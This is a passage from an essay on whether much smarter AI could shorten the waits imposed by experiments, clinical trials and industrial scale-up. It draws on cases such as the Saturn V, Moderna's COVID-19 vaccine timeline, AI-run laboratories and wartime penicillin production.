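Yudkowsky and the researcher Nate Soares think such waits would hold back a much more intelligent workforce less than people expect. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It*, they accept that waiting for results would come to take up most of a fast thinker's time, as Amdahl's law implies, but argue that intelligence can also shorten the waits. Most of the methods they suggest have counterparts in the two programs.

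| Suggestion | Saturn V | Plutonium bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Learn more from existing data | Ten years of research on instability gave no design rules | Bethe's second look at the data from the test without plutonium |
| Find a faster test that is equally reliable | Bombs in the combustion chamber | None for the complete bomb |
| Run many rougher tests in parallel | Firings of smaller engines and a model chamber with transparent walls | Hundreds of implosion experiments without a full bomb |
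| Combine several tests in one | First flight with every stage live | Trinity, which carried hundreds of experiments |
| Build something that works whichever guess is right | Baffles, which damped the waves whatever had started them | A solid core, less efficient than a hollow one but less sensitive to an uneven implosion |

The table supports Yudkowsky and Soares in one respect. Ordinary engineers under pressure found these shortcuts, so better engineers would probably find more of them, and sooner. The savings were also large. The chamber bombs saved hundreds of firings, and the all-up flight saved several launches.

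But most of the shortcuts reduced the number of tests without bringing it near zero. Baffles are the best example of a device that works without a full theory, yet Rocketdyne still needed some 2,000 firings to get them and the injector right. Combining tests also makes failures harder to diagnose. If the first Saturn V had exploded, engineers would have had to work out which of many untried systems was to blame, and they could have done so only because the rocket sent back a huge stream of measurements. As Yudkowsky and Soares say, a faster thinker would be better at this kind of diagnosis, provided that the instruments had recorded the right data.

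Another proposal is to build new tools that run experiments faster, such as a single bacterium engineered to make a whole set of drugs. These tools would also need testing, because even simple devices can fail unexpectedly. In 1945, a stack of wired TNT exploded at the wrong time.

### What Einstein's theory shows

Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. They say nobody tested the theory on new data for eight years, until astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during the eclipse of May 1919 and found that their light had bent as predicted. They argue that this wait delayed no real progress, because careful thinkers could already tell that the theory was right. It explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.

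The eight years must start in 1911, when Einstein first calculated how much the Sun should bend starlight. He completed the theory in November 1915, and it predicted twice as much bending as his earlier figure. A German expedition planned to measure the bending in 1914, but the war stopped it. If it had succeeded, its results would have contradicted Einstein's prediction at the time.

Mercury's orbit drifts 43 arcseconds per century more than Newtonian theory explains (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Einstein's unfinished 1913 version of general relativity accounted for only 18 of them. The 1915 version accounted for all 43, and it had no adjustable number that he could have tuned to fit. This is good evidence that a brilliant person can find in old data what others missed for half a century.

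Conditions are much less favorable for rocket engines. Mercury's drift is a single number that astronomers had measured precisely, and its cause is simple enough that the drift can be calculated by hand. Von Braun's engineers had ten years of research on instability, but it concerned other engines and no theory unified the findings. Unlike a new theory of gravity, an engine also has to work as a machine, with welds that hold.

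Yudkowsky and Soares add that a civilization with spaceflight could have tested the theory in less than a day by comparing clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground. That is true, but building the first satellites also required a long test program.

Their account of GPS is more instructive. They say its satellites carried two clocks, one corrected for relativity and one not, so that the system would work whoever was right. In fact, on the satellite that tested the idea in 1977, engineers had built one clock with a correction they could switch on from the ground. They left it off for about 20 days, saw the clock run fast by almost exactly the predicted amount, and switched it on. The design worked because the engineers knew which two outcomes were possible and could prepare for both, which they could not have done for a failure nobody had imagined.

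### Chaos, missing numbers and interacting parts

Critics of the argument point to systems that resist prediction however clever the predictor is. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every τ days, a forecast stays useful for

T = τ · log₂(Δ/ε)

days, where ε is the error in the starting measurements and Δ is the largest error that the user can accept. Suppose errors double every two days. A forecaster whose starting error is a thousandth of the acceptable one gets about 20 days of useful forecast. Making the starting measurements another thousand times better adds only 20 more days, and that takes better instruments, because no amount of reasoning will reveal the state of air that nobody has measured.

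Chaos matters less for design than this suggests. The burning in a rocket engine is turbulent, and nobody can calculate the path of each drop of fuel, but Rocketdyne only needed to know whether a disturbance would die out. Engineers can often make a chaotic system behave well on average without predicting its details.

Missing measurements are a harder obstacle to overcome. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy notes that two celebrated successes of AI in science relied on a huge number of earlier measurements. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from data that he estimates took 100,000 PhD-years to collect. AI weather models came after more than 50 years of work on simulators and on ways to combine readings from many sensors. AI can extract a great deal from existing data, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But a program like the Manhattan Project starts without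 the data it needs, and someone has to make the measurements, as Segrè did.

Both difficulties arise when parts interact. The failure of the Saturn V's fuel lines involved metal, cold fuel, vibration and air, each of which engineers understood well on its own. Calculation could in principle predict such faults, but it would require simulating every part in every condition it will meet, with accurate numbers for each, and those numbers usually come from tests.

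Duraisamy, who studies turbulence, applies Amdahl's law to commercial aviation. He guesses that AI could speed up about 30 percent of the work, so even perfect AI would make the whole process only 1.4 times as fast. The rest of the work is building prototypes, running thousands of hours of physical tests, getting regulatory approval, and setting up new factories and supply chains. He admits that the percentages are rough and that breakthroughs could change them. His estimate is also based on a fixed amount of physical testing, although the F-1's engineers showed that a good idea can reduce it.

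### How far simulation has replaced physical tests

Nuclear weapons are a striking case of computers replacing tests. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the last in September 1992. For more than 30 years afterward, its weapons laboratories used some of the world's most powerful computers to judge the reliability of the arsenal without further nuclear tests.

Scientists used data from those 1,054 explosions to adjust and check their simulation codes. The laboratories also still run smaller physical experiments, in which they fire giant lasers at tiny fuel capsules, take X-ray pictures of mock implosions and compress plutonium in amounts too small to sustain a chain reaction. And they have mostly maintained and modified designs that earlier tests had proved, so the codes seldom have to predict something far from past experience. The designers of the first implosion bomb had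 no data from past explosions. Modern computers would have done their shock-wave calculations in moments, but the designers would still have needed to know how the explosives and the plutonium behaved to set up those calculations.

Aircraft design shows a similar pattern. Boeing tested about 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767 (in service from 1982) and about 11 for the 787 (in service from 2011). Airflow simulation accounted for much of the drop. Car makers also simulate far more crashes than they stage, though safety agencies still crash real cars before rating them.

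Simulating the 787's wings did not prevent unexpected failures elsewhere in the aircraft. Boeing had estimated that the plane's lithium-ion batteries would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours in total, two batteries failed within days of each other and regulators grounded the fleet.

The T-7A, a training jet for the US Air Force, was supposed to show what digital design could do. Boeing built it around detailed three-dimensional computer models and got from first concept to first flight in about three years, which is very fast for a military jet. The Air Force ordered it in 2018 and hoped to have the first squadron ready in 2024. Tests then showed that the ejection system could injure pilots, especially small ones, and that the aircraft rocked from side to side when its nose was high. Boeing changed the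 flight-control software to deal with the rocking, and the Air Force delayed the first squadron by at least three years. Digital design had shortened the early part of the program, but problems with the ejection system, software and parts delayed the rest.

### Laboratories run by AI

Machines can also shorten the wait for experiments by running them day and night. The best-known early attempt was the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In November 2023 its builders reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and they described the compounds as new. Software proposed recipes based on past publications, robots mixed and heated the powders, and an X-ray instrument examined the products. When a recipe failed, the software chose another. The lab tried 353 recipes, about 21 a day, and 37 percent of them produced their target.

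In 2024 a group of chemists that included Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton disputed the results, concluding that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. The automated analysis of the X-ray data was unreliable, they wrote, and about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different metal atoms share the same positions at random. The computer predictions had assumed that each metal occupied its own positions, so the system counted known disordered materials as new ordered ones. People found this unlisted failure by rereading the data.

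Later systems have worked on targets that are easier to check. In 2025 Ju Li's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described CRESt, which combines AI models with robots that make and test materials. Over three months it explored more than 900 chemical mixtures and ran about 3,500 electrochemical tests, or nearly 40 a day. It found an eight-element catalyst that, in one type of fuel cell, gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. Cameras watched for mistakes such as a misplaced sample, and the AI suggested corrections, but the researchers still did most of the debugging. Li called the system an assistant, not a replacement for scientists.

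In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting the model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory. GPT-5 designed recipes for making a protein outside living cells, robots tried them, and the results went back to the model. Together they tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost of making the protein by 40 percent. People still handled the reagents and improved the laboratory procedures, and the result covered one protein in one system.

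An average round contained about 6,000 mixtures, far more than a person could prepare by hand. The robots increased the number of experiments in each round, but GPT-5 still had to wait for the results of one round before planning the next.

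## Biological time

The robots in Ginkgo's laboratory were making a protein outside living cells, a reaction that finishes within hours. Experiments on living things usually take longer, because researchers have to wait for cells to multiply, for an immune system to respond or for a disease to get worse.

Many of these waits depend on cell division. Each division doubles the number of cells, so growing from A cells to B cells takes log₂(B/A) doublings. Suppose a vaccine stimulates 100 white blood cells that recognize a virus, and protection requires 10 million. That takes about 17 doublings, or a little over eight days if the cells divide every 12 hours. Real immune responses involve several kinds of cell, but this estimate is about right. According to *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic*, Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine produces a protective response about 10 days after the first dose, and protection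 peaks only after the second.

A different method can sometimes avoid such a wait. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis divides about once a day, so growing enough of it from a patient's sample to identify takes weeks. A machine that copies the bacterium's DNA can identify it in about two hours, without waiting for it to grow.

Many delays in biology are administrative. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman lists grants that take 12 to 18 months to arrive and ethics approvals that take many months, as well as mouse colonies that take many months to breed and animals that have to age before they are useful. Blekhman supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5 percent of a project's time, so by Amdahl's law speeding them up would save at most that much.

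Blekhman's main example is Capable, a San Francisco company that says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. The company saved time mostly by building its own mouse facility, getting its protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. This supports Blekhman's view that better software alone would have changed little. It also suggests that much of the usual wait for such tests comes from queues and paperwork rather than physical limits.

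### The calendar of one vaccine

New vaccines usually take years to develop, according to *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines*, but Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, mRNA-1273, took eleven months. It contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The body's cells follow these instructions to make the spike protein that the coronavirus uses to enter them, and the immune system learns to recognize the spike.

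Moderna developed the vaccine with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* (Corbett, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) describes the design, and Moderna's *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing* (2020) gives the dates of the first batch and the first injection. The large phase 3 trial, which tested whether the vaccine prevents illness, began on 27 July according to Moderna's *Clinical Study Report mRNA-1273-P301* (2025). Most of the later dates come from a 2020 briefing document by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes vaccines.

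| Interval in 2020 | Days | What happened | Kind of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 13 January | 3 | Scientists received the virus's genetic sequence and designed the vaccine | Thinking |
| 13 January to 7 February | 25 | Moderna made the first batch for use in people | Manufacturing |
| 7 to 24 February | 17 | Moderna tested the batch and shipped it | Manufacturing |
| 24 February to 16 March | 21 | NIH prepared the first trial and gave the first dose | Review and enrollment |
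| 16 March to 27 July | 133 | Two early trials tested safety, dose and immune response | Biological waiting, enrollment and review |
| 27 July to 7 November | 103 | The phase 3 trial collected enough cases for a first result | Enrollment and biological waiting |
| 7 to 16 November | 9 | Moderna analyzed the cases and announced the result | Thinking |
| 16 to 30 November | 14 | Moderna prepared its request while safety data accumulated | Thinking and biological waiting |
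| 30 November to 18 December | 18 | FDA reviewed the data and authorized the vaccine | Review |

Corbett and colleagues say the sequence came out on 10 January, while Moderna gives 11 January. The difference is probably due to time zones. The announcement date comes from MLO's *FDA set to consider EUA for Moderna’s COVID-19 vaccine* (2020) and the authorization date from *Efficacy and Safety of the MRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine*.

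The calendar covers 343 days, three of which were spent designing the vaccine. Even if the 23 days from 7 to 30 November were also spent entirely on thinking, removing all the thinking would have left 317 days, making the program only 1.08 times as fast.

The longest interval, the 133 days of early trials, was only partly biological time. Volunteers received two doses 28 days apart, and waiting four weeks for the response to the second dose brings the total to 56 days. The other 77 days covered recruitment, analysis, planning and discussions with regulators, many of which overlapped. According to Moderna (2020), starting phase 3 required safety and antibody results from the first trial, a safety report from the second, and animal data showing that the vaccine protected against infection without making the disease worse.

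Regulators had good reason to ask for the animal data. Corbett and colleagues note that earlier vaccines against measles and respiratory syncytial virus had made those illnesses more severe in some children. But the animal studies did not delay the first human dose, because Moderna started making the vaccine within five days of the sequence's release and did the animal work at the same time.

### The work done before 2020

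The three days of design relied on years of earlier work. The spike protein changes shape when it fuses with a cell, and antibodies work best against the shape it has beforehand. While studying the coronavirus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), NIH scientists and their collaborators had found that replacing two of the spike's amino acids with proline locked it in that shape. The same change worked in several related viruses. In January 2020 they made the change on a computer at the matching place in the new virus's spike, within 24 hours and without a new experiment.

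They had already shown that an mRNA vaccine with this change protected mice against a lethal dose of the MERS virus. Moderna had also given its vaccines against other infections to more than 1,400 trial participants. Those vaccines built on a 2005 paper by Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, which found that chemically altering one of RNA's four letters stops the body from reacting to it as an invader. According to Boston Magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna’s Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine*, Moderna and NIH had planned a practice run to see how fast they could respond to a new virus.

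So the vaccine's timeline understates how much it depended on thinking. Corbett and colleagues write that making a protein vaccine the usual way, by first growing a suitable line of cells, typically takes more than a year to yield material for a trial, while mRNA takes weeks. Better thinking had saved most of a year, but it was done before the period the timeline covers.

However, much of that earlier work consisted of mouse studies and human trials. Corbett and colleagues recommend studying the 24 other virus families known to infect people. An AI system could quickly design vaccines for them, but someone would still have to test the designs in animals and volunteers. If that testing were done before an outbreak, it would no longer delay the vaccine once the outbreak began.

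### How long it takes to count enough infections

A vaccine trial cannot show protection until some of its participants fall ill. Half the volunteers get the vaccine, half get a placebo (an inactive injection), and the researchers compare the number of cases in each group. In *A Comparison of Vaccine Efficacy Elements in Advanced Stage Clinical Trial Protocols*, Oloo summarizes five phase 3 plans, all of which specify how many cases the main analysis needs.

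Let N be the number of participants, r the chance that an unvaccinated participant falls ill in a given month, and E the vaccine's efficacy, the fraction of cases it prevents. The placebo group then has (N/2)·r cases a month, and the vaccine group has (N/2)·r·(1 − E). Collecting K cases therefore takes

t = K / [(N/2)·r·(2 − E)]

months. Moderna set K at 151 in its trial protocol, *A Phase 3, Randomized, Stratified, Observer-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Study to Evaluate the Efficacy* (2020). If the vaccine prevented 60 percent of cases, about 43 of the 151 would be in the vaccine group. If it prevented only 30 percent, the level the trial had to rule out, about 62 would be. With 151 cases, the trial had a 90 percent chance of showing that a 60 percent effective vaccine was better than a 30 percent effective one.

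Moderna planned for 30,000 participants, expected to exclude about 15 percent from the main analysis, and assumed that 0.75 percent of the placebo group would fall ill in six months. These figures give 22 cases a month, so reaching 151 cases takes 6.8 months. Because enrollment takes three months, the average participant joins 1.5 months after the first participant. Cases count only from 14 days after the second dose, or 42 days (1.4 months) after the first dose. The total is about 9.7 months, close to Moderna's own estimate of about 10, according to Live Science's *Moderna releases key details on how it's running COVID-19 vaccine trial*.

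The table shows what happens when one or two of these numbers change. It ignores people who drop out.

| Trial | Months from the first participant to the last case needed |
|---|---|
| Moderna's assumptions | 9.7 |
| 60,000 participants | 6.3 |
| 300,000 participants | 3.4 |
| Infection rate four times as high | 4.6 |
| Infection rate ten times as low | 71 |
| 95% efficacy, 151 cases | 11.9 |
| 95% efficacy, stopping at 53 cases | 6.1 |
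| 95% efficacy, stopping at 20 cases | 4.1 |

More participants shorten the trial, but no number can bring it below 1.4 months unless the doses come closer together or cases count sooner. A more effective vaccine prevents more cases, so reaching 151 takes longer, but fewer cases are needed to show that it works. If only one of the first 20 cases were in the vaccine group, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because a vaccine with 30 percent efficacy would produce a split that lopsided about once in 2,700 trials. For this reason, Moderna had planned to analyze the data earlier, at 53 and 106 cases.

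The first interim analysis came at 95 cases, with 90 in the placebo group and five in the vaccine group, which gives an efficacy of 94.5 percent. By 21 November there were 196 cases. The first 95 had taken 103 days and the next 101 took only 14. About 0.7 percent of the placebo group were added as cases in those two weeks, nearly the share Moderna had expected in six months. Some may have fallen ill earlier and been awaiting confirmation, but the main reason for the speedup was that the epidemic was surging across the United States, which is partly why the trial finished early.

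By then the number of cases was no longer the only constraint. The FDA wanted half the participants to have at least two months of follow-up after their second dose. It reasoned that side effects plausibly linked to vaccines generally start within six weeks, and that less than two months of follow-up could not show whether protection lasted. Half the participants had received their second dose by about 22 September, so the trial could not meet this standard before about 22 November, however many people fell ill.

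If everyone had received the first dose on 27 July, the two months of follow-up would have ended on 24 October, about a month sooner. FDA could also have accepted six weeks of data, which would have saved about two weeks but left less margin for late side effects. The six weeks depend on how the immune system works, but FDA chose the extra two weeks to reduce risk.

Waiting longer would not have revealed every side effect either. When none of 15,000 vaccinated people has a particular reaction, researchers can be 95 percent sure only that it affects fewer than about 1 person in 5,000. A rare heart inflammation, mostly in young men, emerged in 2021, after millions of people had received mRNA vaccines.

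### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In a deliberate-infection trial, also called a human challenge trial, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then expose them to the germ, so they don't have to wait for chance infections. In March 2020 the bioethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed such trials for COVID-19 vaccines. If exposure infected half of unprotected volunteers, researchers with 50 people in each group would expect 25 infections in the placebo group and one or two in the group that got a 95 percent effective vaccine. With 28 days between doses, 14 days for immunity to develop and 14 days of observation, they would have a result after about 56 days, instead of the 103 that Moderna's trial needed.

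British researchers began the first deliberate-infection study of the coronavirus in March 2021, with 36 unvaccinated volunteers aged 18 to 29. Of the 34 they analyzed, 18 became infected and none became seriously ill. The researchers had to manufacture the virus to medical standards, get ethical approval and find a suitable dose, so the method was not ready in time to test the vaccines of 2020. Deliberate-infection trials also provide little evidence about old or sick people, whom it would be wrong to expose, and a trial with 50 vaccinated volunteers is too small to detect rare side effects.

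The time saved for Moderna's vaccine would therefore have been modest unless thousands of other people had received it for safety monitoring at the same time. Even if a large safety trial had started on 16 March, it would have reached two months of follow-up around 13 June, about six months before the actual authorization. That schedule would have meant injecting thousands of healthy people with a vaccine never tested in humans. It would also have required thousands of doses in March, when Moderna had only just made its first small batch.

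Deliberate infection is more useful when a disease is rare. Moderna's trial would have lasted almost six years at a tenth of the infection rate the company assumed. Moderna had earlier produced a Zika vaccine in 10 months, according to Boston Magazine, but Zika then became so rare that an ordinary trial could not test whether any Zika vaccine worked. In 2016 the FDA licensed a cholera vaccine, Vaxchora, largely because it had protected volunteers who drank cholera bacteria.

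### Better candidates and fewer failed trials

Moderna's vaccine succeeded on its first attempt, but most new drugs fail. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, found that between 2011 and 2020 a drug had a 52 percent chance of passing phase 1, which mainly tests safety, and a 29 percent chance of passing phase 2, the first real test of whether it works. The chance was 58 percent in phase 3 and 91 percent in the regulator's final review. A drug entering phase 1 therefore had about an 8 percent chance of approval.

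A company that tried one drug at a time, with two-year phase 2 trials and a 29 percent success rate, would wait about seven years on average for its first success. If better design doubled the success rate, the average wait would fall to about three and a half years. Running ten trials at once at the original 29 percent rate would give a 97 percent chance of at least one success after two years, if the drugs fail for unrelated reasons. As with the fighter prototypes, though, each trial would still take two years.

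AI has sped up the first steps of drug discovery. In mid-2025 Chai Discovery reported that its model Chai-2 had designed antibodies from scratch for 52 targets, with at most 20 designs for each. About 16 percent of the designs bound to their targets, compared with less than 0.1 percent for earlier computational methods, and half of the targets had at least one design that bound. These are the company's own figures, and they cover only binding in the laboratory. To work as a drug, an antibody must also stay in the body long enough, avoid provoking an immune reaction and affect the disease.

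Results from patients are less impressive. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted AI-discovered drugs that had completed trials. Of the 24 that had completed phase 1, 21 succeeded, well above the usual rate. Of the 10 that had completed phase 2, 4 succeeded, which is close to the usual rate, although with so few drugs the true figure could be from about 12 to 74 percent. AI may have become good at designing molecules that people tolerate without becoming much better at choosing biological targets for them.

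Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, comes closest to a drug that AI created from start to finish. AI suggested the protein to block and helped design the molecule, and the company had a candidate for animal safety studies about 18 months after picking the target. In June 2025 it published a trial of 71 patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 milliliters more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. The result is promising, but each of those two groups had fewer than 20 patients. Publication came more than three years after the first human dose, and approval would require larger and longer trials.

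Recursion, another AI drug company, had less success with a known compound that its software picked by analyzing images of cells. The compound was meant to treat cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which abnormal clusters of blood vessels form in the brain. In a trial of 62 patients, scans after a year suggested that the highest dose was shrinking the clusters. Longer follow-up did not confirm the effect, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. A better analysis of the first year's scans might have cast more doubt on the effect, but only the later scans could show that it was false.

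Drugs get through trials faster when their benefits appear quickly. In December 2025 the Japanese company Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. Its discoverers relied mainly on physics simulations, with some help from machine learning, so it is only partly an AI drug. The trials could measure success after 16 weeks because doctors could see by then whether patients' skin had cleared.

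### Measuring something sooner

When an important outcome takes a long time to appear, researchers can look for a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that reliably predicts it. In HIV drug trials, they once waited to see who developed AIDS or died. In the 1990s regulators began to accept the amount of virus in the blood as a substitute, and trials could produce results within months.

COVID-19 vaccines later benefited in the same way. Moderna's first phase 3 trial had to count illnesses partly because nobody knew what antibody level would protect people, and its protocol included blood tests to help find out. By 2022 regulators trusted antibody measurements enough to judge updated boosters by them. FDA asked manufacturers at the end of June 2022 to target the newest Omicron variants and authorized the boosters on 31 August, without a trial that counted infections. It relied on human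 data from a slightly different booster and mouse data for the new ones. Immune responses were no faster than in 2020, but researchers no longer had to wait for people to catch the virus.

A surrogate can also mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave certain heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were a warning sign of sudden death. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, 63 patients on the drugs died, against 26 in a placebo group of nearly the same size. The drugs had suppressed the irregular heartbeats but killed people in some other way. An AI system could have found the link between irregular heartbeats and death in existing records, but doctors already knew about it. They lacked evidence of what would happen when a drug changed the heartbeat.

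Human tissue and computer models can replace some of the earlier tests. In 2022 scientists at the company Emulate reported a study of only 27 drugs, in which small devices lined with human liver cells correctly flagged 87 percent of the drugs known to harm the liver and none of the safe ones. Animal tests had missed many of the harmful drugs. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to gradually replace animal tests of antibodies and some other drugs with such methods.

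These tools would probably save little time, because animal studies often run alongside other work, as they did for Moderna. They would mainly spare patients and companies from bad drugs. Trials can also use software that predicts how each patient would have fared without treatment, a method that European regulators accepted for some trials in 2022. A trial can then get an equally precise answer from fewer patients, but each of them still has to take the drug for the full period.

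### Effects that take years to appear

The best argument that medicine will stay slow is that some harms and benefits take years to develop. The length of a trial is roughly the time before an effect can appear plus the time needed to count enough cases of it. Adding participants shortens the counting but not the delay before the effect. That delay was 42 days in Moderna's trial and can be several years for a cancer.

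For decades, doctors prescribed hormone pills to women after menopause, and many believed the pills protected the heart. The Women's Health Initiative tested a combination of two hormones in 16,608 women and stopped the trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because the risks had exceeded the benefits. An increase in breast cancer became apparent only after about four years. A trial with ten times as many women would have given a more precise answer in the fourth year, but it might well have found no increase in the second. For a drug meant to prevent dementia or slow aging, the wait could be much longer.

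In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because researchers are testing drugs that barely work, so they need many patients and a long time to detect the benefit. The arithmetic of Moderna's trial supports this, since 20 cases can be enough to show that a very good vaccine works. But his argument applies mainly to detecting benefit, because a very effective drug can still cause harm ten years later.

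Even when biology is slow, patients don't have to wait for every answer before they get a treatment. For example, a trial of the vaccine against human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer, would have taken decades if it had counted cancers. Researchers instead counted the abnormal growths that come before the cancer, and the FDA approved the vaccine in 2006. In 2020, a Swedish study of about 1.7 million girls and women found 88 percent less cervical cancer among those vaccinated before age 17. The vaccine was already preventing cases during the 14 years between its approval and that evidence.

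Early approval is safer for treatments that patients can stop. Someone taking a daily pill can quit when a problem appears, though quitting will not cure a cancer that the pill has already caused. A vaccine or a permanent change to a patient's genes cannot be undone, so it is reasonable to ask for more evidence before approving one.

Since 1992 the FDA has given some drugs for serious diseases conditional approval based on a surrogate endpoint, requiring the company to confirm the benefit later. Ian Liu, Edward Cliff and Aaron Kesselheim examined 46 cancer approvals of this kind from 2013 to 2017 and found that, after more than five years, later trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in only 20 cases. Some of the other 26 may work, but many patients took drugs with unproven benefits.

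Early access can also prevent a trial from collecting the evidence that would answer the remaining questions. Moderna had planned to wait about two years before telling participants whether they had received the vaccine or a placebo. Once the vaccine was authorized, it was hard to justify leaving people on a placebo during a pandemic, and Moderna began offering them the vaccine, as *Efficacy and Safety of the MRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine* describes. FDA had suggested giving each group the other injection without telling anyone the order, which would have vaccinated everyone while preserving some of the comparison.

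AI could help most by finding early markers of disease that regulators can trust. Some of the necessary years have already passed, because projects such as UK Biobank have been storing blood samples and health records from half a million people since 2006. An AI system could search these records for markers without waiting for anyone to fall ill. Researchers would still need trials to show that changing a marker changes the disease. For each new way of treating a slow disease, at least one of those trials would probably have to last as long as the disease takes to develop.

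## Scale-up from the laboratory to mass production

A drug that passes its trials helps few people until a factory can make it in quantity. Moderna made its first trial batch of COVID-19 vaccine in 25 days but did not deliver hundreds of millions of doses until mid-2021. Scale-up, which means turning a laboratory process into reliable mass production, takes time because the process behaves differently at a larger scale.

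### Why a process that works on the bench fails in a plant

A 10,000-liter production tank is about 21.5 times as tall and as wide as a one-liter laboratory flask of the same shape, so it has 10,000 times the volume but only about 460 times the surface. Each liter in the tank therefore has less than a twentieth as much wall through which to lose heat. A heat-producing reaction that stays lukewarm in the flask can overheat in the tank and ruin the product or explode.

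With the same stirring power per liter, mixing also takes nearly eight times as long in the tank, so an ingredient that spreads through the flask in five seconds needs almost 40 seconds. In the meantime, some parts of the tank have too much of it and others too little. Contamination also becomes more expensive, because a stray microbe spoils 10,000 liters instead of one flask.

Small losses at each step also compound. A ten-step process that keeps 90 percent of the material at each step ends with only 35 percent of it. If each step kept 98 percent, the process would end with 82 percent. Assembled products have a similar problem with tolerances, the small errors in size that a design allows. If each of a machine's 1,000 parts has a 99.9 percent chance of fitting, only 37 percent of the machines will have every part fit.

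Engineers can calculate a tank's heat loss before building it, and they can estimate mixing fairly well. They have more trouble predicting which valve will let in a microbe or which weld will leak, so companies usually build an intermediate-sized pilot plant first. The builders of Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant skipped that step.

### Penicillin

The mold that makes penicillin needs oxygen, so scientists at Oxford University at first grew it as a mat on top of shallow broth in bottles, trays and hospital bedpans. To make more, workers had to fill, sterilize and empty more containers. The broth contained only about two units of penicillin per milliliter (a unit measures the drug's power to stop bacteria from growing), and treating one patient could take the penicillin from about 2,000 liters of broth. In February 1941 the Oxford team treated a policeman with a severe infection. He began to recover,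 but the penicillin ran out and he died.

Manufacturers replaced the bottles with deep, stirred tanks, where the mold grew throughout the broth while pumps forced air through it. The air had to be sterile because some bacteria destroy penicillin. The stirring whipped up foam, and the growing mold gave off heat that the operators had to remove. Pfizer, a Brooklyn chemical company that had already grown molds in deep tanks, converted an old ice factory and opened it in March 1944 with 14 tanks of about 28,000 liters each.

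Meanwhile, biologists got more penicillin from each liter of broth. At a US Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, they fed the mold lactose and corn steep liquor, a by-product of making cornstarch, and raised the yield at least tenfold. They also tested molds from many places, and in 1943 found their best one on a cantaloupe from a Peoria market. Its descendants yielded about 250 units per milliliter in tanks. Scientists then damaged the mold's genes with X-rays, which led to a strain that made about 500 units, and with ultraviolet light, which led to one that made about 900. A common dose of 100,000 units took at least 50 liters of broth at two units per milliliter, but about a tenth of a liter at 900.

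| Year | US penicillin (billion units) | US synthetic rubber (thousand tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Almost none | 8 |
| 1942 | Almost none | 22 |
| 1943 | 21 | 232 |
| 1944 | 1,663 | 763 |
| 1945 | 6,852 | 820 |

Penicillin output grew 79-fold in 1944 and about fourfold in 1945. Three years passed between the policeman's treatment and the opening of Pfizer's plant, and better thinking could probably have saved some of that time. The improved broth needed no new equipment, and deep tanks were already in use for other products. The search for strains would have been harder to shorten. Nobody in 1944 could read the mold's genes, so researchers caused mutations at random and tested the survivors. Each survivor had to grow for days before they could measure its yield. Modern biologists can target particular genes, so they have fewer strains to test, but each strain still takes as long to grow.

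### Synthetic rubber

The synthetic rubber program started from a more developed process. Manufacturers had made good tires from neoprene, another synthetic rubber, as early as 1934. Rockoff explains that the German company I.G. Farben invented Buna-S, the type the government chose for most of the program, and that Standard Oil scaled up the laboratory process. Buna-S forms as tiny particles in soapy water, which carries off the heat, so plants could run large reactors without the overheating that spoils many such reactions.

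Synthetic rubber output grew roughly 90-fold between 1941 and 1944, by which time it had made up for the lost imports. In 1945 Americans used only about 14 percent as much natural rubber as in 1941. Output hardly rose in 1945 because the program was already large enough.

### Liberty ships and what their builders learned

Output also rises after a plant opens, even if nobody enlarges it. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labor needed to build an airframe fell by about 20 percent each time the total number built doubled. Economists write such a learning curve as

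hₙ = h₁·n^(−b)

where h₁ is the labor for the first unit, hₙ is the labor for the nth, and b is about 0.32 for a 20 percent fall. The hundredth airframe then takes about 23 percent as much labor as the first.

Liberty ships became the standard example of wartime scale-up. The first, the *Patrick Henry*, took 244 days to build, and the average eventually fell to about 42. According to the history blog Naval Gazing (2021), shipbuilders met the output targets set for them in February 1942, while American industry as a whole reached only about 60 percent of its targets.

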